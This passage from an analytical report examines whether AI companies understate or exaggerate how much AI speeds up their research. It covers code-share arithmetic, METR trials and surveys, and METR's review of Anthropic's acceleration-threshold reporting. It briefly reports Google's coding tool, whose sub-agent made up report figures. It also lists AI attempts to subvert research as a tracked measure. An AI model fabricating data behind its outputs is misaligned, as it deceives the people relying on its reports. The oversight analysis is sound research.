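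Markus Brinsa, a consultant, comes closest to holding this view. His *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's public statement in August 2026, that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, with a private version of the same report that expressed less certainty. "That gap is the story," he writes. He is concerned with a figure near a threshold, the kind of figure on which the selective reading focuses. The further claim, that Anthropic is frank about code because code is harmless, is this report's reconstruction.

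Chan and colleagues offer more systematic support. They proposed 14 measures of research automation and rated how sensitive each would be for a company to share.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of research skill | Low | Companies will probably publish strong results for marketing and recruiting, and may omit weak ones |
| Staff estimates of their productivity gains | Low | The answers are subjective and tell competitors little |
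| Gains in computing efficiency | Low to moderate | Leaders may want to show off, while laggards may not |
| AI working alone, compared with people and mixed teams | Low to moderate | One result could undermine marketing claims, another could alarm the public |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High | The answers reveal strategy and how the company makes decisions |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Moderate to high | The incidents could damage confidence and expose vulnerabilities |

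Flattering measures are easy to share and awkward ones are hard to share, much as we would expect on the selective reading. But the reasons mostly concern competitors and reputation, and hardly involve safety duties. Staff surveys do not fit the selective reading well, because they are easy to share but bear directly on whether a model can automate research. For example, the Claude Opus 4.5 system card included a survey on whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

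Chan and colleagues also mention a way a company could understate AI's role without deciding to. Researchers who report how much AI shaped an important choice may play down its part to protect their own reputations. Figures based on those reports would be too low even if the executives who published them believed they were accurate.

The weakest part of the selective reading is its premise that disclosing the share of code written by AI is harmless. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports on an internal model that, unprompted, has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A company that had publicly said AI wrote most of its code and led a quarter of its research would have trouble arguing that its model lacked this ability. It could still rely on the word "unprompted", since most coding agents work on instruction.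 Even so, a company planning several years ahead would see a risk that its current claims could become evidence under a future law.

### The promotional reading

A month after Google announced its 75% code share in April 2026, its employees were sharing jokes about it. 404 Media (2026), a technology news site, described dozens of memes from Memegen, an internal message board, many posted around the start of Google's annual developer conference. One contrasted an AI that writes an operating system on the conference stage with the AI an employee actually uses, which makes up data fields. Another showed an employee who submitted an enormous AI-written code change as a dancing Barbie, and the colleagues who had to review it as Oppenheimer staring into the distance.

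The most popular example 404 Media described, with more than 400 upvotes, was a screenshot of Jetski, Google's internal coding tool. An employee had asked it where the numbers in a report came from, and Jetski replied that a sub-agent had simulated them, in other words made them up.

Employees also gave the reporter more ordinary accounts. One said that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code, but that everything else had become one, including testing, build times and human review. He said he could easily generate 100 individual tasks with AI, but finishing the job took as long as ever. He also described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", that is, to exaggerate how long a project would have taken without AI.

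That allegation matters more than the memes, because every estimate of labour uplift depends on such a guess. An employee who says a task would have taken ten days without AI, when it would have taken four, makes AI look two and a half times as helpful. If managers reward such answers, a company's internal estimates will be too high even before its executives make public claims.

Still, the allegation comes from one anonymous employee, and memes about internal tools come mostly from people who are unhappy with them. Google told 404 Media that it encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools and refines the tools in response. The complaints are also consistent with the 75% figure, because AI can write three-quarters of the code and still leave reviewers with a backlog.

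A public dispute that April had shown how differently insiders describe the same company. According to Willison (2026), the programmer Steve Yegge passed on a Google friend's claim that the company's engineers had adopted AI about as thoroughly as those at the tractor maker John Deere, with 20% using agents heavily, 20% refusing AI outright and the rest relying on chat tools. Google's Addy Osmani answered that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". A week later, Yegge said that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly backed him up.

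The two sides were partly discussing different things. Osmani's figure counts engineers who used an agent at least once in a week, and some of them may have done most of their work another way. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* adds that some Google DeepMind teams had permission to use Anthropic's Claude Code, which reportedly caused friction among employees. This is awkward for a company promoting its own coding tools, but it is little evidence that its engineers find AI useless.

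Other technology companies quote figures like Google's. In another article, 404 Media wrote that technology executives "love to brag" about them. It cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said AI had written up to 30% of the company's code, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who expects 95% by 2030. Companies had also begun to boast about how much they spend on AI tools, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". OpenAI's figures for its researchers' daily use of AI could be seen as an example of this.

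Alarming claims can be promotional too. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, prominent critics of the industry's marketing, argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026) that talk of "runaway" models lets a company blame its product for what was really poor security. They were writing about hacking incidents and other public feats, not code shares, but their argument weakens the candour reading, which assumes that frightening statements go against a company's interests. A company may benefit from such a statement if it also makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible.

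Staff can also overestimate the gains from AI without intending to promote it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares two surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gains. The typical answer rose from a factor of 2, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, to the factor of 4 that Anthropic reported for Mythos. Todd accepts that the gain was growing quickly but doubts its size, partly because the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to respond. Greenblatt estimated that the true increase was a factor of about 1.6. If he was right, Anthropic's staff overstated their productivity gain by a factor of about 2.5.

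Regulators have shown that some companies do lie about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over what Fortune (2024) called "AI washing". The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said they had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that they agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud* describes civil and criminal cases against Ilit Raz, founder of the bankrupt recruitment start-up Joonko.

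In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) blames the competitive pressure firms face to look technologically advanced. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, launched its own campaign against misleading AI claims in September 2024. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) finds that scrutiny has since intensified.

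These cases show that firms have an incentive to exaggerate and that some do. They are a poor guide to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which plainly have the technology they describe. A case against Delphia can't settle whether these companies exaggerate the technology's effect. Enforcement may even lead the largest companies to report lower figures. A company about to sell shares has strong reason to have its lawyers tone down an impressive productivity claim, so a cautious number in its filings might have nothing to do with fear of safety duties.

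The companies' own caution is the main evidence against the promotional reading. Anthropic warned that its figure for code per engineer overstated the productivity gain, and Pichai put Google's gain in engineering velocity at only about 10%. A company making promotional claims might add a warning like Anthropic's to seem credible, but it would be less likely to volunteer a figure as low as Google's.

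### How one company could do both

The selective reading, that companies say too little, and the promotional reading, that they say too much, can both be true of one company because they concern different figures. Imagine that AI writes 70% of a company's merged code and that its leaders privately believe AI has sped up progress by a factor of 2.2. Its sales staff exaggerate the first figure to customers, who reward large numbers, by saying that AI writes "up to 90%" of the code. Its risk report, written for people who might act on a large number, understates the second as "somewhat below 2", just short of the threshold in the company's safety framework.

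A company could exaggerate its speedup in marketing and understate it in safety reports without anyone coordinating this, because marketing and safety teams write for different readers and may never compare drafts. An outsider who checked only the marketing would conclude that the company exaggerates and might then wrongly assume that its true speedup is below the one in the safety reports.

Anthropic faced both kinds of audience on 26 October 2026. The FTC demanded that the company's executives testify in an investigation of harm to consumers, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic was also pitching investors that day on one of the largest share offerings in history. The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI ran to 50 pages each and covered marketing materials as well as security incidents. Nothing suggests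 that boasts about AI-written code prompted the investigation, but investigators can evidently examine a company's advertising, so advertising carries some risk.

The two incentives conflict when investors and regulators read the same speedup figure. As Cotra notes, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors might welcome that news, but a company determined to stay under its threshold would have preferred to omit it. However, securities lawyers prefer a prospectus to list every risk they can identify, so the statement is weaker evidence of candour than it would be in a blog post.

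### Four questions that divide the readings

Which reading a published code share supports depends on how closely the share tracks research speed. If a higher share reliably meant faster research, a company that published its share would be revealing most of what it is supposed to hide under the understatement hypothesis, which would support the candour reading. If a company can reach 75% with little change in its pace, the figure can be set aside, as in the selective reading. This would also support the promotional reading, particularly if companies let listeners mistake the share for a speedup.

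If a company promptly announced that it had crossed one of its thresholds, that would support the candour reading. Estimates that stayed just below the threshold would support the selective reading. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it says it may imminently meet. Anthropic could be understating its progress, or the two could honestly disagree about how to measure it.

Companies that fear regulation may have a motive to understate research speedups, and their lobbying is evidence of whether they do fear it. A company that lobbies for binding rules on automated research has less reason to hide the figures that would trigger them, unless it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more. If a company warns about AI in public but fights such rules in private, its warnings are poor evidence of candour.

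It is hard to infer a company's motive from what it withholds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. A company hiding its speedup would want to redact many of the same passages as one protecting its research methods, and might well give the same explanation.

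## What a share of AI-written code implies about research speed

Google has announced that AI generates 75% of its new code. Inferring a research speedup from that share takes four conversions: from the share of code to the amount of code, from the amount of code to labour uplift, from labour uplift to the pace at which algorithms improve, and from that pace to overall progress. Each requires information that the share does not contain, so the share alone does not show that Google's research has become several times faster.

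### From code share to code output

Let *s* be the code share and *h* the amount of code that people still write by hand, as a fraction of all the code they wrote before AI. Total output, as a multiple of the earlier total, is then

code output = h ÷ (1 − s)

A company could announce that AI writes 80% of its code whether its total output had stayed the same or grown fivefold. If engineers write a fifth as much by hand as before, output relative to its earlier level is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. AI has only replaced typing, and if the engineers spend the time they save on instructing the AI and checking its work, their labour uplift is also 1. If they write as much by hand as before and AI adds the rest, relative output is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. On the same two assumptions, Google's 75% share could reflect anything from no extra code to four times as much code as before.

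The share also becomes harder to interpret as it rises. Suppose engineers now write a tenth as much code by hand as they once did. A share of 90% then means total output is unchanged, 98% means it is five times higher, and 99% means it is ten times higher. Few companies can measure their share that precisely, because it depends heavily on which code they count. Outsiders therefore need a separate figure for output. Anthropic has published one, reporting an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer.

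### From code output to labour uplift

In July 2026, Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total effective output. Kwa began with a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs together after raising each to a power. The inputs here are code and everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas, experiments and written results. If researchers spent a fraction *β* of their time on coding before AI, and AI helps them with nothing else, then

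labour uplift = (code output)^β

If researchers spend half their working time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This is much smaller than eight because extra code helps less and less unless they also have more ideas to test.

The one-half figure is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. Kwa fixed it there for simplicity but acknowledged substantial uncertainty. Under the same formula, the uplift rises from about 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding to about 4.3 if they spent 70%.

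Kwa did vary another assumption, how easily code can substitute for other research work. The estimated uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91, because two quite different situations could produce the same eightfold rise in code output. If code is of little use without other work, researchers finish their coding quickly and move on to whatever is holding them up. They spend just 17% of their time on coding, so total code output can rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The hours this frees for other work bring the overall uplift to 2.75. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers spend 83% of their time on coding, so AI needs to make each hour only 4.8 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.91.

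This stability is partly luck, because the effect of substitutability cancels out when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the constant *e*), which is close to eight. A reported threefold or thirtyfold rise would give a wider range.

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a script for one chart, than with code that could ruin an expensive training run. When Kwa assumed that high-stakes code gets a third as much help, measured on a logarithmic scale, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

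All of these figures weight a line of code from 2026 the same as one from 2024, but it may well be worth less, because AI models can be verbose. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa took a rough central value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the rise. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 times and later eight times that old level. The switch from human to AI style can't explain growth that came after it, unless the AI's code became more verbose as people stopped reading it.

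Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks". Suppose a researcher spends an hour with AI on an interactive chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If the chart is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, AI has sped up the task by a factor of 20 and raised the value of that hour by a factor of two. A companion note by METR (2026) turns this into a general ordering, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

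uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones people would have done without AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose once they have it. Research speed depends on a quantity between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new ones. A company that measures how much faster its staff complete their current work will tend to overestimate this quantity, and a company that times them on last year's work will tend to underestimate it. Both companies could describe their result as a productivity gain.

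Kwa's formula also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may be writing more code because agents have made it fun or because their employer encourages it. The eightfold figure is also an average over contributors, so a few people who run many agents could raise it without much change for the median researcher.

Kwa settled on 2.5 as a central estimate and thinks an uplift below two would require very large effects from one or more of these problems. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing about 2.5 times as much useful code, which implies an uplift of about 1.6, the square root of 2.5. Rush also objected to drawing so strong a conclusion from a single metric. Kwa calculates that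 the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive. Anthropic's published figures are therefore consistent with an uplift anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.2, even if coding is assumed to be exactly half of the job.

The same arithmetic can reconcile Pichai's two figures for Google in spring 2025, an AI-written share of code well over 30% and a velocity gain of only about 10%. If coding takes half of working time, a 10% gain requires 1.21 times as much code. With AI writing 30% to 35% of that code, Google's engineers would still have been writing about 80% to 85% as much by hand as before. That is quite plausible, so both figures could be right.

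### From labour uplift to overall progress

If researchers work twice as fast, they find better algorithms less than twice as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power. The simple model used earlier for the imaginary company estimates the pace of progress by multiplying labour by computing power for experiments, each raised to an exponent. Cotra treats the two inputs as about equally important, so with fixed computing power the pace rises with the square root of labour uplift. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, but also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

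Better algorithms are only one source of better models. Companies also use more computing power each year to train them, and AI's help with research does not speed up that part. Since a model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, the growth rates of the two add together. If algorithms supplied a fraction *w* of growth before AI began to help, and labour has a power of *a*, then

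progress speedup = w × (labour uplift)^a + (1 − w)

In an illustrative case, engineers merge eight times as much code and used to spend half their time coding, so their labour uplift is 2.83. The square root of that is 1.68, so algorithms improve 1.68 times as fast. If algorithms supplied half of earlier growth, the progress speedup is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.68 = 1.34. This company could say that its engineers produce eight times as much code, while its models would be improving about a third faster than without AI.

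The result moves a good deal when the last two assumptions change, even with labour uplift held at 2.83:

| Power of labour in algorithmic research | Progress speedup if algorithms supply half of growth | Progress speedup if they supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 1.71 |

AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.18 in the top left corner and by 1.71 in the bottom right, although the code output is the same. None of the combinations reaches two, Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress. A lower labour uplift would reduce every figure. With an uplift of 1.6, which follows from Rush's example, the central result falls from 1.34 to 1.13.

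### Working backwards from a doubling

In November 2026, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, worked backward from METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI research caused the doubling and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms had to account for the whole speedup. Cotra estimates that this would require them to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The formula above also gives 2.5 if algorithms supply two-thirds of growth and 3 if they supply half.

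Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. Labour uplift has to be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9. It then has to keep rising to hold the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months, but warns that it could be substantially more or less.

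An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in every calendar day. This is more than the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way. Cotra suspects that Anthropic could not have achieved this no matter how many people it hired.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. Their reports are weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Cotra derived the 10 from the acceleration rather than measuring it, so it cannot also be evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

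Anthropic's code figures from the second quarter of 2026 suggest an uplift of perhaps 2.5 and a progress speedup well below two, but METR's estimate for the year to October 2026 seems to require an uplift several times larger. Anthropic's newer models may have closed some of the gap by the autumn. AI may also help with much more than code, and Kwa's formula leaves out that help.

Computing power offers another explanation. As researchers become more productive, a company has more reason to give them computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if Anthropic scaled up its research compute in proportion to AI's uplift, AI's own share of the acceleration would fall below half. By Greenblatt's numbers, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. That takes a labour uplift of about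 5.3 if computing power for experiments stays on its old path, but only 2.5, Kwa's central estimate, if such computing power also rises to 2.5 times its old path. In the second case, AI's help on its own would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.44, even though benchmarks would show capabilities improving twice as fast.

Whether that company has crossed a threshold for progress attributable to AI depends on whether it counts the extra computing power as a result of AI or as a separate cause, and honest people could do either. In a more extreme case from Kwa, a company's computing power grows eightfold in two years while labour uplift reaches about 3.5. Its research would be going 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached a factor of two.

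Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double overall progress differ more than tenfold:

| Estimate | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Greenblatt understands its model | About 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 now |
| Anthropic in April 2026, as Greenblatt reads it | About 40 |

Kwa's figure is the lowest because it covers only research speed and leaves out training compute. It uses Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute, and adding Greenblatt's last step raises it from 3.5 to 5.3.

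Anthropic's figure of roughly 40 comes from a remark that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the company observed, at a time when its staff were reporting an uplift of four. Greenblatt was very sceptical and asked the company to publish its model or show it privately to outsiders. The figure is consistent with the chain, in which an uplift of 40 doubles progress if labour has a power of 0.25 to 0.3, around the bottom of the range that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible. A company would choose such a number if it believed computing power was the main bottleneck, or if it wanted its threshold to stay out of reach. In either case, it would not have to misreport how much AI helps its staff.

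### What happened in companies and experiments

Economists have tested the early links of the chain on ordinary companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, covering about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, often because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted a tool with firms that had not yet adopted one, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

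After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, saved 20% more changes and submitted 23% more pieces of code for review. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggest code as an engineer types, had smaller effects. To see whether the extra code became finished software, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms completed. Those counts rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%. The predicted time to complete a task did not change, so firms had not moved on to bigger tasks.

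Much of the gain disappeared in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. If engineers spent half their time coding, 30% more code would mean about 14% more output by Kwa's formula, just above the 12% ceiling. But the formula assumes that extra code doesn't affect the rest of the job, and at these firms it made more work for other people. Anthropic has also reported that code review is a bottleneck.

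These results do not apply directly to AI companies. Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting a tool, and many engineers there may hardly have used it. A 30% rise is also much smaller than Anthropic's eightfold rise, and Anthropic's researchers have better models and more reason to automate code review as well. The study is still good evidence that the amount of code can grow considerably faster than the amount of useful work.

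*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a small trial, found a wider gap. It followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on large, mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers defined each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't look more productive by splitting up their work or padding their code.

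Developers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks when they had AI, a labour uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers also tended to write more lines of code with AI, so the trial is an example of code output rising while productivity fell. It is weak evidence about current agents, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and many of them had never used that editor.

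METR (2026) tried to update the trial but ran into trouble because developers had come to like AI too much. Starting in August 2025, it recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones and collected data on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones, or uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

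METR thinks its estimates of the speedup from AI are probably too low. Some developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Other developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

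METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the study compares two AI models, it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI, which could be much larger. It also covers only a single task with a clear score, the kind of work AI agents tend to do best.

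The remaining evidence is self-reported. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent believed that AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

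| Date | Median estimate of how much AI multiplies the value of work |
|---|---|
| March 2025, from memory | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | 2 |
| March 2027, as a forecast | 2.5 |

The ordering of old and new tasks predicts the gap between speed and value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. By this measure the academic is now 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website has little value. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answered their employer's surveys in this way. If value gains at Anthropic were the same fraction of speed gains as in METR's survey, the reported fourfold uplift would shrink to between about 1.9 and 2.7. This crude adjustment gives a result close to what Kwa inferred from the code figures.

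Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and most respondents were paid.

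The survey and the code figures have different weaknesses, wishful thinking in self-reports and padding in code counts, but both point to a labour uplift of around two in the first half of 2026. In the central version of the chain, that uplift gives a progress speedup of about 1.2. A company that reported that speedup in spring 2026 would have been in line with the outside evidence, however high its share of AI-written code was.

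### What a code share can still show

A low code share is more informative than a high one. If AI writes 5% of a company's code and people write as much as before, total output is up by only about 5%, so AI-written code cannot have doubled productivity. Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so coding agents can hardly have sped up its research much before then. Outsiders can therefore use the share to roughly date the end of the pre-AI period that serves as the baseline for Anthropic's threshold, although researchers were already getting help from chatbots with debugging and ideas.

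The share of code written by AI also shows whether staff have adopted the tools, provided the company keeps counting the same way. Once the share passes 90%, it can't rise much further, so any later acceleration has to come from something other than a higher share, such as AI choosing better experiments. The share also indicates how much of the codebase no person wrote, which matters to anyone worried about hidden flaws or about researchers no longer understanding their own systems.

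Outsiders could estimate research speed better from how researchers divide their time, how many lines AI writes for a job that took people a hundred, and how quickly computing power for experiments is growing than from the share of code AI writes. Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least some of the doubt about how much AI-written code is verbose or barely useful. Anthropic's September measurements are a step in this direction because they cover research work beyond coding and how the company allocates its computing power. Such figures are also more sensitive than a code share. Competitors would like to know how fast a company's experimental computing power is growing, and a regulator could use the same number to estimate how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

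## What Anthropic reported about its twofold-acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for how fast the company's AI is improving. In 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public statements about that threshold with Anthropic's private writing about it. This is the closest available test of selective understatement, because understatement involves a gap between what a company reports and what it believes, and outsiders normally see only the reports.

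### What the threshold measures

Anthropic calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version of its RSP that took effect in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold requires that overall capabilities be improving, or be expected to improve, "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" from before AI contributed much, and that the increase be "plausibly attributable" to automated research.

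Observed acceleration therefore has to reach a factor of 2, but AI's own contribution can be smaller. If models were improving 2.1 times as fast as before, with AI responsible for a factor of 1.7 and extra hiring for the rest, Anthropic could still find the increase plausibly attributable to AI.

Whether a company has reached the threshold also depends on the baseline. Suppose its models used to gain an average of 10 points a year on some index, with one long stretch at 12 points a year, and now gain 20. They are improving twice as fast as their earlier average but only 1.67 times as fast as during that stretch. Anthropic's definition uses the faster rate as the baseline, so the company has not reached the threshold.

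Anthropic has changed the definition over time. The RSP it used in 2025 had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for a model that could cause two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. The July 2026 definition keeps the factor of two but compares the current pace with an earlier best instead of an earlier average, which, other things equal, makes the threshold harder to reach. Its causal condition looks easier to meet, because it requires only a plausible link between the model and the acceleration. A company that selectively understates its speedups would be expected to redefine an awkward figure in a convenient way, but these two changes seem to have opposite effects.

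Crossing the threshold has also had milder consequences for Anthropic since February 2026, when the company replaced its implied commitment to pause with the goals in its safety roadmap. If the July version works the same way, the main drawback of announcing a crossing would be publicity. That could still be a considerable drawback for a company about to sell shares, since the announcement would give legislators an official figure to quote.

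### The February report

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any field was very low. AI research is the field where Anthropic can most easily observe automation.

METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions offered too few gradations, and the framing was poor. These flaws matter more for measuring acceleration than for detecting full automation. If a survey asks a yes-or-no question about whether a model can replace a researcher, almost everyone will answer no until replacement is close, even if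 the model has already made researchers much faster.

Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. A single answer can matter in a small survey, and this mistake presumably made the model look slightly less capable. But it is very weak evidence of understatement, because people make clerical mistakes in both directions and Anthropic gave its reviewers enough information to catch this one. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company shared additional non-public materials for the review.

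METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, reword the questions, offer finer-grained answers and publish other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR also wrote an updated review covering the expected changes.

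METR criticized Anthropic for not showing that its models were as limited as it said, but came to believe that they were, so the criticism is not evidence of understatement. Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic privately thought its models were more capable. The February report is more useful as a baseline, because it shows that Anthropic was assessing research automation largely through staff opinion just before its models began to approach the limits of its other tests.

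### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. The company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

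By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from the "very low" rating that METR had reviewed in February. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as unchanged but notes that Anthropic was now less confident in it. The company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure how much better a new model was. A company without a working test has to rely on judgement, which makes it easier to understate a speedup and harder for anyone to detect the understatement.

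The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, had the power to request an external review of the report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger investigation, and Anthropic gave it a private version of the report along with extensive other data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But the reviewers thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". They also judged that the public report "overall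 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Chan and Huamani (2026) quoted that judgment in their Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which the public version left out. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

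Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best guess, so the company did not understate its central estimate, but it did leave out its uncertainty. If, for example, Anthropic privately thought there was a 35% chance that it had passed a factor of 2, the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be true, but a reader would assume the chance was far below 35%. This omission is serious for an early warning threshold, which is meant to alert people before anyone is sure.

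The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such measurement, so the figure alone can't show that the acceleration was below twofold. Anthropic did have some grounds for leaning towards a value below 2. The 1.97 came from one leading indicator, and the company believed that its overall estimate erred on the high side.

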